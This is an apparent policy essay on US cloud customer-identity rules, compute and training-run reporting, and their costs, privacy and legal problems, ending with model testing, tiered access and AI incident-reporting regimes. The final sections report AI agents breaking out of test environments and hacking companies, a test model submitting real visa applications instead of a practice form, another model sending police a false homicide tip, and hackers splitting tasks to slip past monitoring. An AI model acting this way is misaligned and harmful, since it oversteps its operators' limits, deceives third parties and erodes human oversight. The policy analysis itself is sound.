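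The order was aimed at hackers who rent ordinary servers and move on before investigators can identify them. American servers also appeal to these hackers because an attack from a rented machine in Virginia looks like domestic traffic and is less likely to arouse suspicion than the same attack from abroad. Such a server can cost a few dollars a month. The order set no compute threshold and did not mention AI.

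It also authorised "special measures", under which the Commerce Department could forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in particular countries, if they had a record of using American servers for attacks.

The department took three years to publish a proposed rule under the order. In the meantime, President Biden's order of October 2023 extended the task to AI. Cloud companies would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until the department settled on technical conditions, a model legally had those capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and its developer used a cluster above the 2023 order's other threshold. Because this definition depended on computing power rather than hacking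 ability, it would have covered a very large weather model but not a small model trained entirely on break-ins.

### What the 2024 proposal would have required

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined the two orders.

| | Identity check | Special measures | Training report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which customers | every foreign customer | foreign persons or countries that the department names | foreign customers training a large model |
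| What triggers it | opening an account | a finding by the department | the provider's knowledge of the training |
| Does size matter? | no | no | yes |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) defined cloud rental broadly to include free trials, whole machines, and virtual private servers, which are slices of one physical machine rented out separately. Each provider would have to write and follow a "customer identification program" suited to its size and risks.

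Take a criminal outside the United States who wants one small server from which to launch attacks. To open the account, he would have to supply:

- his full legal name, a street address, and the place from which he would use the server;
- his means of payment, down to the card number or the cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and a telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which he connects, with the date and time of each connection.

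If he applied as a company, he would also have to name its "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over it or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would have to verify all this before opening the account, using documents, some other method, or both, and would need a "reasonable belief" that it knew who he was. For cases where it couldn't form that belief, its program would have to set out when to turn him away, when to give him restricted access while the checks continued, and when to close the account. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after he closed the account or last used it.

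An identity check might expose a careless criminal, but a professional would use somebody else's passport and card and might well get through. Even so, an investigator a year later would find a payment trail and a list of connections, while a provider that asked no questions might have only a throwaway email address. The U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that the rule was partly meant "to facilitate law enforcement requests for such records". Catching a hacker after an attack is a more modest aim than preventing the attack, but a more realistic one.

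The easiest way around the checks would be to pose as an American. Once a provider decided that a customer and all the beneficial owners were "U.S. persons", the rest of the rule would no longer apply to that account. Providers would have to use reasonable diligence before accepting the claim, so in practice they would have to run some checks on Americans too. The term also covers anyone located in the United States, so a criminal there could be exempt without lying.

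The proposal dealt more firmly with resellers, the other obvious route. A foreign reseller of American cloud services would have to run the same identity checks on its own customers, and the American provider would have to make sure it did and stop supplying it if it did not. An American reseller would count as a provider in its own right, but could adopt the program of the company it rented from. Enforcing the checks on resellers would probably hinder hackers more than anything else in the rule, because a reseller that allows anonymous customers lets hackers avoid forging an identity. Enforcement would be difficult because American providers would have to supervise resellers in dozens of countries, whose customers they never meet.

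Under the proposal, the department could also exempt a provider from the identity checks if it ran a good enough programme to detect and deter abuse, including by watching for "red flags", or patterns of activity that suggest an attack. This exchange makes sense for hacking, because a provider can notice a server probing thousands of other people's networks even if the customer passed the identity check with a stolen passport.

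The special measures in Trump's order would let the department decide instead of the provider. If it found that many people in a country were using American cloud services for attacks, or that a particular person had done so repeatedly, it could ban their accounts or attach conditions to them. A known gang would then need new names and new front companies. A measure against a whole country would have a greater effect, but almost everyone affected would be an innocent customer.

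### Knowing about a foreign training run

Whether a provider had to report a foreign training run depended on what it knew. The proposal used the export-control regulations' definition of "knowledge", which includes certainty and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. If a provider rented 40,000 Rubin chips to a foreign AI company and saw them all running at full capacity for weeks, it could hardly claim not to know about a training run just because the customer never used the word "training".

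The department left the technical conditions for a reportable model to later rules, so the proposal set no compute threshold. It did list ways such a model might help an attacker, including finding software flaws, choosing targets, tricking people by email and spreading disinformation.

A provider would have 15 days to report. Whether that is fast enough depends on how long before training the 15 days begin. The 40,000 Rubin chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 18 days at 40% utilisation, so if the customer signed up and began training on the same day, a report on the last permitted day would arrive about three days before the run ended. If the customer came through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have 15 days to inform the provider, and the provider's report would not be due until day 30, about 12 days after the run ended. However, large customers usually book capacity well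 in advance, and the proposal's definition of a transaction included deals that the parties had only proposed, so the government might hear of the run months before it started.

None of this would matter for an ordinary criminal, since very few gangs could pay for 10^26 operations or would want to, but a foreign state could pay for them. The report would give US officials the name of the customer, or of its front company, in time to ask the provider to look more closely, though it would not by itself stop the training.

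The rule never took effect. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the instruction behind the training reports but kept his own 2021 order, so the identity checks still had a legal basis. The proposal was still pending in March 2025. When Smith asked Congress in December 2026 to make cloud companies check their customers, evidently no general American rule required them to do so.

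California came close to requiring checks at around the same time. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to anyone who operated a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. When a customer was going to use enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep the records for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut the customer's work down promptly.

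Unlike the federal proposal, SB 1047 made no distinction between Americans and foreigners, so the criminal in Ohio would not have been exempt because of his address. But the bill's cluster duty applied only to customers who rented enough computing power to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. It would not have covered someone renting a single server, or even a few hundred chips for a weekend. California's later law, SB 53, dropped the cluster duty entirely.

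### From hackers to China

Much of the recent effort on customer checks has aimed to limit China's access to advanced AI chips rather than prevent hacking. The United States restricted exports of these chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them through the cloud. In July 2023 a member of Congress introduced a bill to forbid American support for such remote use by anyone in China or Macau.

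Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected it to shrink the American share of the cloud market while China focused on building its own chips or found access elsewhere. They also saw an advantage in foreign developers depending on American machines, since the United States can regulate American cloud companies. They proposed identity checks instead, so that the government would learn who was using how much computing power and could cut off the few customers it worried about. The checks could serve two purposes from the start, and restricting Chinese access has since had more political support than the other.

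This is plain in a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule made it easier to sell some chips to China. Until then the bureau had presumed that it would refuse a licence to export NVIDIA's H200, a successor to the H100. It now considers applications case by case, provided that the exporter meets a list of conditions, and several of them are customer checks:

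- the exporter must send the bureau a description of how the Chinese buyer will check its own customers;
- the exporter must list everyone who is meant to rent the chips remotely and who is located in, or has its headquarters or parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela;
- if the buyer rents the chips out, the exporter must verify that the buyer will keep barred users away from them, and from any algorithm trained on them;
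- the buyer may not pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone whom the licence application did not name, unless the bureau agrees.

In some ways this goes further than the 2024 proposal, because it covers inference as well as training and still applies to the finished model after it leaves the cluster. But it bars armed forces, military intelligence services, makers of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and missiles, and parties on certain American blacklists, and does not list hacking as a reason to bar a user. It also requires that the total processing power exported to China and Macau stay below half of what American customers have received, and that these exports not delay any American order. These conditions reflect a government's worry about a rival country's total computing power.

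A criminal hacker could easily get around these requirements. A gang that has no military ties and isn't on a blacklist is free to rent chips. The exporter lists remote users when it applies for the licence, so a customer who arrives a year later won't be on the list and will go unnoticed unless the buyer's own checks identify him. The rule also covers only particular chips sent to China and Macau, so the hacker can rent different chips in Frankfurt. It might catch a Russian military intelligence unit that rented H200s in Shanghai under its own name, but such units presumably don't use their own names. The bureau addressed remote access again in an interim final rule on November 16, 2026.

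US export law was written for goods that cross a border, which leaves a gap when someone in Beijing uses a chip in Virginia remotely. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would close that gap by extending the 2018 export-control statute to foreign persons who use controlled technology over a network. The Commerce Department could then require a licence for the use of a chip, as it does for its sale.

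The bill's effect on criminals would depend on which chips and customers the department chose to cover. Export controls on computing apply mainly to advanced chips, so the cheap servers used in most attacks would probably remain as easy to rent as before. For advanced chips, the effect could be larger than the bill's sponsors intended. A cloud company that faces penalties for renting to a barred Chinese customer has to identify all its foreign customers, so a foreign gang that wanted advanced chips to run an open-weight model would have to pass the same check.

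The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill, is less strict because it would make reporting by cloud companies voluntary. The companies most likely to volunteer are large ones that already watch for abuse and have a reputation to protect. A hacker could avoid being reported by renting from a company that had not volunteered.

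## The case against: cost, privacy and legal authority

The organisations that opposed the Commerce Department's two 2024 proposals thought they were an expensive and intrusive way to keep foreign hackers off American machines, though few disputed that aim. Some also doubted that the department had the legal power to carry them out.

Their harshest filings were about the customer checks. The other proposal, on clusters and training runs, would have affected at most 15 rich companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the department to require annual reports instead of quarterly ones. That change would remove most of the early warning. Larkfield, the fictional developer with 30,000 chips in Ohio, made its plans in February and finished training in September. If it had to report only once a year, in January, officials would first hear of the model four months after training ended.

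### What the checks would cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that customer checks would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because the bureau didn't know how many companies the rule would cover.

| | Customer checks | Cluster and training reports |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | 25 to 1,837 | 0 to 15 |
| Hours of work | about 245,000 to set up, then 84,500 a year, plus 127,000 to deal with resellers and training reports | 5,000 a year |
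| Yearly cost | $0.27 million to $171.7 million | about $0.8 million |

The 5,000 hours come to about $785,000 at $157 an hour, the bureau's rate for a lawyer's time with overheads. That is trivial when divided among a handful of companies that own 100,000-chip clusters, so cost is no argument against cluster reports.

For customer checks it might be. About two-fifths of the $171.7 million is the work of checking people, and the bureau's figure fits this sum:

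1,837 companies × 1,000 new accounts × 0.33 hours × $118 per hour ≈ $71.5 million.

That makes 20 minutes and $39 per check. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized cloud providers, data centres and web hosts, called these numbers wildly unrealistic. It cited a 2022 survey in which global banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review and took 31 to 210 days to complete it. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a checking programme.

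The comparison with banks is weaker than it looks. In the same survey, most banks did 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, and nearly all had teams of 500 to 3,000 people. That is at most eight reviews per employee per month, a pace that seems to fit investigations of corporate clients. Checking one person's passport would take a web host much less work, though tracing the beneficial owners of a foreign company could well take days.

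The coalition's objection to the estimated number of customers is stronger. The bureau assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 relevant accounts a year. A host that signs up 100,000 foreign customers a year would pay $3.9 million even at $39 each. The coalition also points out that the internet has nearly 200 million live websites, many of which might count if the rule covered ordinary web hosting.

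Supporters can answer that the proposal would have let a provider skip the identity checks if it had a good enough programme for detecting abuse. The think tank IST began studying whether providers could qualify for this exemption as a consortium, which might spare small firms from each building their own programme. One serious attack can also cost its victims more than $171.7 million, so the checks would have to prevent only a few to save more than they cost.

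Opponents argue that the checks might not prevent any abuse. They rely on a 2023 report by the president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse of American infrastructure. But the committee also said that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the question, and the bureau admitted that it lacked the data to put a precise value on the benefits. Neither side had good evidence, which is a bigger problem for supporters of the checks because they were proposing a measure that would cost money.

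### Small providers and large ones

A programme for checking customers costs roughly the same to design whether it serves a thousand customers or a million. An expense of $1 million would be negligible for Microsoft but might force a small web host to close. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce about the customer checks, warned that small providers already struggle to afford tools for analysing logs and stopping fraud, and asked for lighter duties for smaller firms.

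The bureau considered exempting small firms but decided against it, because hackers could then use those firms to attack everyone else. Most relief for small providers has this problem. An exemption for hosts with fewer than 50 employees, for example, would show hackers which hosts to rent from. Letting American resellers adopt their supplier's programme would cut the cost of designing one but not the cost of running it.

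Critics have made a similar charge against Microsoft's 2026 plan, because Microsoft could easily afford to follow its rules and smaller rivals could not. Microsoft replies that large providers would share their tools for checking customers. Sharing would lower small hosts' costs, but they would then depend on a competitor for permission to take on customers, unless a neutral body ran the tools.

Still, customer checks do not seem to be simply a benefit to incumbents. The Chamber's members include global cloud companies, yet in 2024 Voci asked the government to revise or rescind Trump's 2021 order, which suggests that those companies did not expect the checks to win them the market. The cost of any provider-level check that reaches ordinary servers falls unevenly, whatever Microsoft's motives are.

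For now, cluster reporting affects only very large companies, because only they own clusters above the threshold. But chips keep getting faster, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms. The bureau said it would update the threshold, which would solve this problem if it followed through.

### Customers who would go elsewhere

Voci's other main worry was how Europe would react. The EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, over the access that American agencies might have to the data. European regulators have scrutinised American cloud companies since then. They also dislike the CLOUD Act, which lets American investigators obtain data that American companies hold abroad. A rule that makes those companies collect European customers' identities and internet addresses would look like another way to give American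 agencies access to Europeans' data. It would help European politicians who want to keep American clouds out, and Chinese providers who, according to Voci, sell below cost in emerging markets.

A joint letter from several trade associations, submitted by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), warned that checks could erode trust in American providers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, added that customers who leave may end up with less secure services, which hackers can more easily abuse.

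The usual reply is that other countries should adopt the same checks, as they have for banks. Voci reasonably objects in its filing that banking checks rest on decades of cooperation between governments and on shared international standards, and that cloud providers have neither. Until they do, an American rule would send some business abroad. More of it would probably come from small customers, who can move a website in an afternoon, than from companies with thousands of machines to transfer.

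Some hackers would also move to careless hosts overseas. This would be a partial success for the rule, because their traffic would no longer blend in with domestic traffic, though opponents count it as a failure.

Voci suggested limiting the checks to customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting those from allies such as NATO members. A German car-parts maker could then rent servers without being checked. A Russian hacker could also avoid the checks, but he would need an accomplice from an exempt country.

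This objection largely does not apply to cluster reports. They describe the owner's machines rather than its customers, and an American company's foreign branches would also have had to report, so moving the chips to Norway would not have let the company avoid reporting.

### Passports and anonymous hosting

The proposal exempted Americans from identity checks, but CDT looked at how customers would prove they were American. A driving licence wouldn't be enough, because foreign visitors can get one, so customers would need a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate. A provider facing penalties for mistakes would probably keep copies as evidence that it had checked. A rule aimed at foreign hackers could therefore lead web hosts across the country to store copies of Americans' passports.

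Foreign customers would fare worse, because the provider would have to keep their records for two years after they stopped using the service, even if they were harmless. CDT thought this was out of proportion to the risk and conflicted with European privacy law, which often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was most concerned about people living under repressive governments. The bureau had written that cloud rental included "proxy services", which pass a user's traffic through another machine. The coalition feared this term could cover virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections many people use to get around censorship. Providers would then have to identify VPN users abroad or turn them away. The coalition said the department should not require everyone "in effect to get a license to use the Internet". Consumer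 Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) also warned of a threat to free speech online. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) objected to the collection and disclosure of user information.

Redrafting the rule could solve part of this problem. People using a VPN can't install their own software on the provider's machines, so a sentence in the rule could exclude VPNs. CDT proposed other changes: list the acceptable documents, make providers destroy their copies promptly after confirming that a customer is American, and keep less data on foreigners for less time. The bureau had already dropped a requirement to collect national identity numbers. It also believed that many providers already collected the other required information, although earlier commenters had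 said that companies normally asked only for an email address and a means of payment.

Redrafting the rule cannot preserve anonymous hosting, however. A check that identifies a hacker also identifies an exiled journalist who runs a news site from a rented server, and she then has to trust the provider to keep her file secure for as long as it holds it. Supporters can rightly say that most customers who pay by card have already given up their anonymity, but she may have paid in cryptocurrency to keep hers.

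If customer checks applied only to people using enormous amounts of compute, such as 10^26 operations to train a model, they would spare a dissident who rents a small server in secret to stay out of prison, but they would also miss a hacker who rents a cheap server. Checking small accounts is what harms privacy, and it also provides most of the checks' use against ordinary hackers. I don't see how a legislature could keep that benefit without the harm.

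### Files worth stealing

Identity records are also valuable to thieves. CDT warned that a provider holding two years of names, card numbers and connection logs would become an attractive target for the kind of attack the rule was meant to discourage. The danger is greatest at small hosts, which would hold the same documents as Microsoft with a fraction of its security staff. Thieves could use stolen passport scans to open accounts with other hosts. The telecommunications committee similarly predicted that the market in stolen identities would grow to meet attackers' demand.

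Cluster reports would create a separate government file of training plans and security measures, which Sastry and colleagues feared would attract spies. The clusters' locations are the least sensitive part of the file, since they are hard to hide anyway.

The description of how a developer guards its weights is much more useful to a thief than the rest of the report, and it is also the part officials most need. Officials could read it at the developer's offices without taking a copy, or record only whether the security met a standard. Either approach would leave less sensitive information in government files. Any reporting duty creates some record that could be stolen, so the risk can't be eliminated, but a careful government could reduce it to a tolerable level.

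### Whether a law on industrial supply covers AI reports

The two proposals rested on different statutes because they covered different people. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act for American companies' own clusters and models. One section of the act lets the president demand reports from anyone when the information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act. Under the same section, this power "includes" studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

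The argument against the bureau is that the president may collect information to administer the act, and the act is about supply, not public safety questions such as whether a commercial chatbot can write malware for a criminal. The act defines national defence as a list of programmes, among them military production, energy, homeland security and space, plus "any directly related activity". If every widely useful technology is directly related, the list excludes almost nothing. Industry studies also end, whereas these reports would continue every quarter for as long as a company kept building large clusters or training large models.

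Some of the text also supports the bureau's defenders. The word "includes" suggests that studies are one example of the power rather than its limit, and homeland security is on the list. The proposal's emphasis on military suppliers ties the reports to supply, and its Federal Register text describes them as an "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry, which sounds like a study with no end date.

The rule never took effect, so no court decided whether the bureau had the authority to issue it. A single survey like the one in January 2024 looks fairly safe legally, since the bureau has long surveyed industries. A permanent duty to report is more doubtful, especially where it concerns hacking by criminals, because that has the least to do with supply. But this objection is to the statute the bureau chose, and Congress could remove it by passing a law that requires the reports.

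### What emergency powers allow

The department relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for the checks on foreign customers. During a declared emergency, this law lets the president regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the proposal went beyond this power, because a provider can't identify foreign customers without questioning everyone, and a rental between an American host and an American customer involves no foreign interest. The government could reply that regulating foreigners requires first asking who is foreign. That seems reasonable if providers only have to ask a short question at sign-up, but less so if they have to require a passport.

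IEEPA also bars the president from regulating the exchange of "information or informational materials" across borders, even indirectly. The coalition thought that checks on proxy services and on the systems that look up website addresses would violate this ban. The objection is much weaker for bare server rentals, so a narrower definition of cloud rental would probably resolve it.

The coalition also objected that the department planned to announce the technical conditions for a reportable AI model later, in "interpretive rules" issued without public comment. Because those conditions would determine who had to report, the coalition said they were law and the public was entitled to comment on them. The coalition seems right, and the department could have fixed the problem by putting a number in the proposal.

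### The limit on handing over customer data

The most damaging legal objection concerned the reports on foreign customers who train large models. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects the records of people who use "remote computing services", which it defines as computer storage or processing offered to the public, a definition that nearly matches cloud rental. A provider may not give the government a customer's name, address or payment details unless officials obtain a subpoena, court order or warrant, or a narrow exception applies. The proposed rule required providers to send the department those details within 15 days, without a subpoena.

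Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, concluded that the department's proposal conflicted with the Stored Communications Act as written. The proposal did not mention the conflict. Neither man's career suggests hostility to investigators. Salgado prosecuted computer crime before running Google's dealings with law enforcement, and Litt was the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence. They reasoned that a regulation or an executive order can't override a statute. IEEPA is also a statute, but it is general and dates from the 1970s, and courts normally let a later and more specific law prevail. Congress could have included an exception for presidential emergencies in the 1986 act but did not.

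CDT reached the same conclusion and went through the exceptions. The emergency exception requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which a month of training on rented chips would not normally create. CDT also rejected the exception for customers who consent. A provider might still try writing consent into its contracts, and a foreign company that wants 40,000 chips would probably sign, but a court might not accept consent that the government had in effect ordered. Officials can already use a subpoena in a criminal investigation or a national security letter in a counterintelligence case, but they first need to know which customers to ask about, which is the information the report was meant to provide.

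The conflict does not affect the other duties. CDT accepted that making providers collect and keep identity records raises no problem under the 1986 act, and a company that reports its own cluster isn't disclosing a customer's records. But even voluntary reports about customers conflict with the act, because it restricts what a provider may choose to tell the government as well as what officials may demand. The Cloud Security Act, the June 2026 bill on voluntary reporting, would relax the limit on what providers may choose to tell.

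### The exemptions on offer

CDT's amendments would leave most of the customer proposal working. Investigators would need a subpoena to see the records, and providers would keep fewer of them. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted the department to withdraw the rule, but it also listed exemptions that it would accept as a minimum for providers whose policies or contracts let them suspend service for illegal use:

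- no identity checks for services sold mainly to individuals and small businesses;
- for other services, the provider could treat anyone who signs up from an American internet address as American;
- the provider could believe a foreign individual's own statement of who he is, unless it had a specific reason for doubt.

For training reports, the provider could rely on the customer's own word that his model did not meet the technical conditions.

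These would greatly reduce the cost. They would also let in a foreign criminal who wants one small server, because most such servers are sold to individuals and small businesses. If his chosen service did not qualify, he could connect through a VPN with an exit in Virginia, and the provider could treat him as an American.

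## The case for watching models and attacks instead of machines

A criminal who gets past a cloud provider's identity check still has to attack someone. If he uses a commercial AI model, he also has to tell it what he wants. Some people would focus on models and attacks instead. They would test what models can do, restrict the dangerous abilities, watch how customers use the models, and learn from attacks that still happen.

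Critics of cluster reports argue that a cluster's chips reveal little about whether it will be used for hacking. A cluster that trains a weather model looks the same as one that trains a model to break into banks. The company that makes a model can test what the model does, and it receives every request that customers send to its online service. The victim of an attack, or the firm that guards the victim's network, can see what the attacker did.

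The best argument on this side is that fixing a software flaw, unlike reporting a cluster, works against every attacker who would have used the flaw, including one who downloaded his AI model, stole it, or never used AI.

### Testing models before release

Testing measures a model's hacking ability directly, while a compute threshold only estimates it. Testers give the model ordinary tools and a target, such as a simulated company network, and record how far it gets without help.

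Trump's June 2026 order relies on a test of this kind. The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop the test, and the NSA will run it on new models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to get the score it wants. Participating developers can ask whether a model they are still working on is likely to count as a frontier model.

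Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order's 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts, also extend to some operators of critical infrastructure. A power company could probably find many flaws in its own software in 30 days, but installing the fixes might take longer because the company can't shut down the grid for updates.

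Senator Mark Warner called parts of Trump's order "a rehash" of Biden's, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. The comparison is fair, although Biden's order was compulsory.

A high score is good evidence that a model is dangerous, but a low score is weaker evidence that it is safe. The testers may not have found the best way to use the model, and someone may later train it further or give it better tools.

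### Who gets the full model

A developer that finds its model dangerous can still release it to some people and not others. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. An outside review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. This slightly weakens the case for Glasswing, since defenders mainly need to find flaws.

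Anthropic now offers one underlying model in two tiers, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The safeguards in an earlier version of Fable, released in June, passed some requests to a weaker model.

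Tiers exist because a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang may send exactly the same request, asking whether a certain program has a security hole. The developer often can't tell them apart from the request, so it asks who they are before giving them the less restricted version. This is a know-your-customer check, much like the one that web hosts opposed in 2024. But it applies only to organisations that want unusual abilities, so an exiled journalist who rents a small server anonymously doesn't have to go through it.

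A determined gang could break into an approved customer's account, or find wording that gets past Fable's safeguards. Restricting a model also gives defenders only limited time. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, the head start that Glasswing gave defenders in April would have run out between August and November. It may have lasted longer, because Mythos Preview was far ahead of the trend.

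### Reading the prompts

When a developer runs a model on its own service, software can compare customers' requests with known patterns of abuse and flag accounts for staff to review. The staff can then close an account, search for others that share its payment card or internet address, and warn the intended victim. A company that only rents out servers normally doesn't see the prompts sent to models running on them.

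Anthropic used this kind of monitoring in 2025 against a group it linked to the Chinese state. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims. The hackers had split their attack into harmless-looking tasks and posed as a security firm, so a single request revealed little and Anthropic had to look at many requests together.

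A ban is easy to evade. The hacker can sign up under another name, move to a developer that watches less closely, or download a model and stop using online services. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, which its supporters tend to overlook. Civil liberties groups objected to web hosts keeping copies of passports, and a record of everything a person has asked a chatbot is much more intimate than a passport.

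### The order and the accord of September 2026

So far the developers do most of this work themselves, but by the autumn of 2026 their own agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. On September 29 Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The companies agreed to set up robust internal controls, have an outside auditor check that they work, and form a board committee to receive the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

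The companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This wording suits a model that misbehaves on its own, but it fits poorly when a human hacker deliberately uses the model to break into a bank.

The White House's executive order of the same day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), is mostly about vocabulary. It requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. Stanciuc notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) that the legal definition stays the same in the meantime.

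According to press reports of their terms, neither the order nor the accord covers reporting of clusters or checks on cloud customers. The discussion of data centers at the White House that day was about how to make them more popular with their neighbours. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Google and Meta signed the accord.

### The October directive on incidents

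Trump announced a task force on AI on October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The task force had its first case within the week.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic told a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real visa application on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It did this once in May and 19 times in August. The State Department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on October 8.

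The next day the Force's leaders announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". They said companies must also remedy any harm, cooperate with the police, and put safeguards in place to prevent a repeat. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, printed the statement in full and noted that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. The Force also did not define "incident".

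Nor did it cite a statute. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, which is a weak basis for a duty meant to cover every AI company. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, concluded that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. A press statement can't create a legal duty by itself. Although there were doubts about its authority, the Commerce Department's proposed rule on clusters at least named a law and carried a fine and a prison term.

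The Force does have informal power. One of its leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies for deceiving consumers, and another is a Pentagon undersecretary. The companies that signed the accord would be unwise to ignore these officials, though a developer with a good lawyer and no government contracts might risk it.

At its first formal meeting on October 15, the Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It put Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael in charge of building an early-warning system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

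A day later, three federal agencies published more detailed voluntary practices. These define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also set up channels for reporting near misses, and ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause before restarting a system. But Hoefer notes that actions directed by an adversary don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. The most developed part of the federal scheme therefore mostly leaves out human hackers who trick a model into helping them, so whether officials hear about those hackers depends on Michael's system.

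Criminal law applies to him more directly. The White House's June order directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The main statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, so it suits cases where a person directs an attack much better than cases where an AI agent carries one out without being told to.

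### Other incident laws

Several other laws and one bill have a clearer legal basis than the directive.

| | Deadline for a report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force directive | "immediately" | declared mandatory in October 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | in force |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | from the start of 2027 |
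| EU AI Act | without undue delay | in force |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (US Congress) | 7 days | bill from June 2026 |

The weakness of these laws is their definition of an incident. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met it. The New York and Illinois laws will require faster reports, but they use essentially the same definition, so possibly nobody will have to file any.

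OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Specialists disagree about whether OpenAI had to file. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether even this incident was reportable, since the break-in did not kill anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure or seriously damage property.

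The bill in Congress would go further. *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, says developers would report to the Commerce Department and could face fines of up to $2 million. Reportable events could include a model's attempts to gain unauthorised access and signs that it has dangerous hacking abilities, so developers might report a problem before it harmed anyone. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, also thinks Congress could set up a reporting system, though he blames the recent failures on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented.

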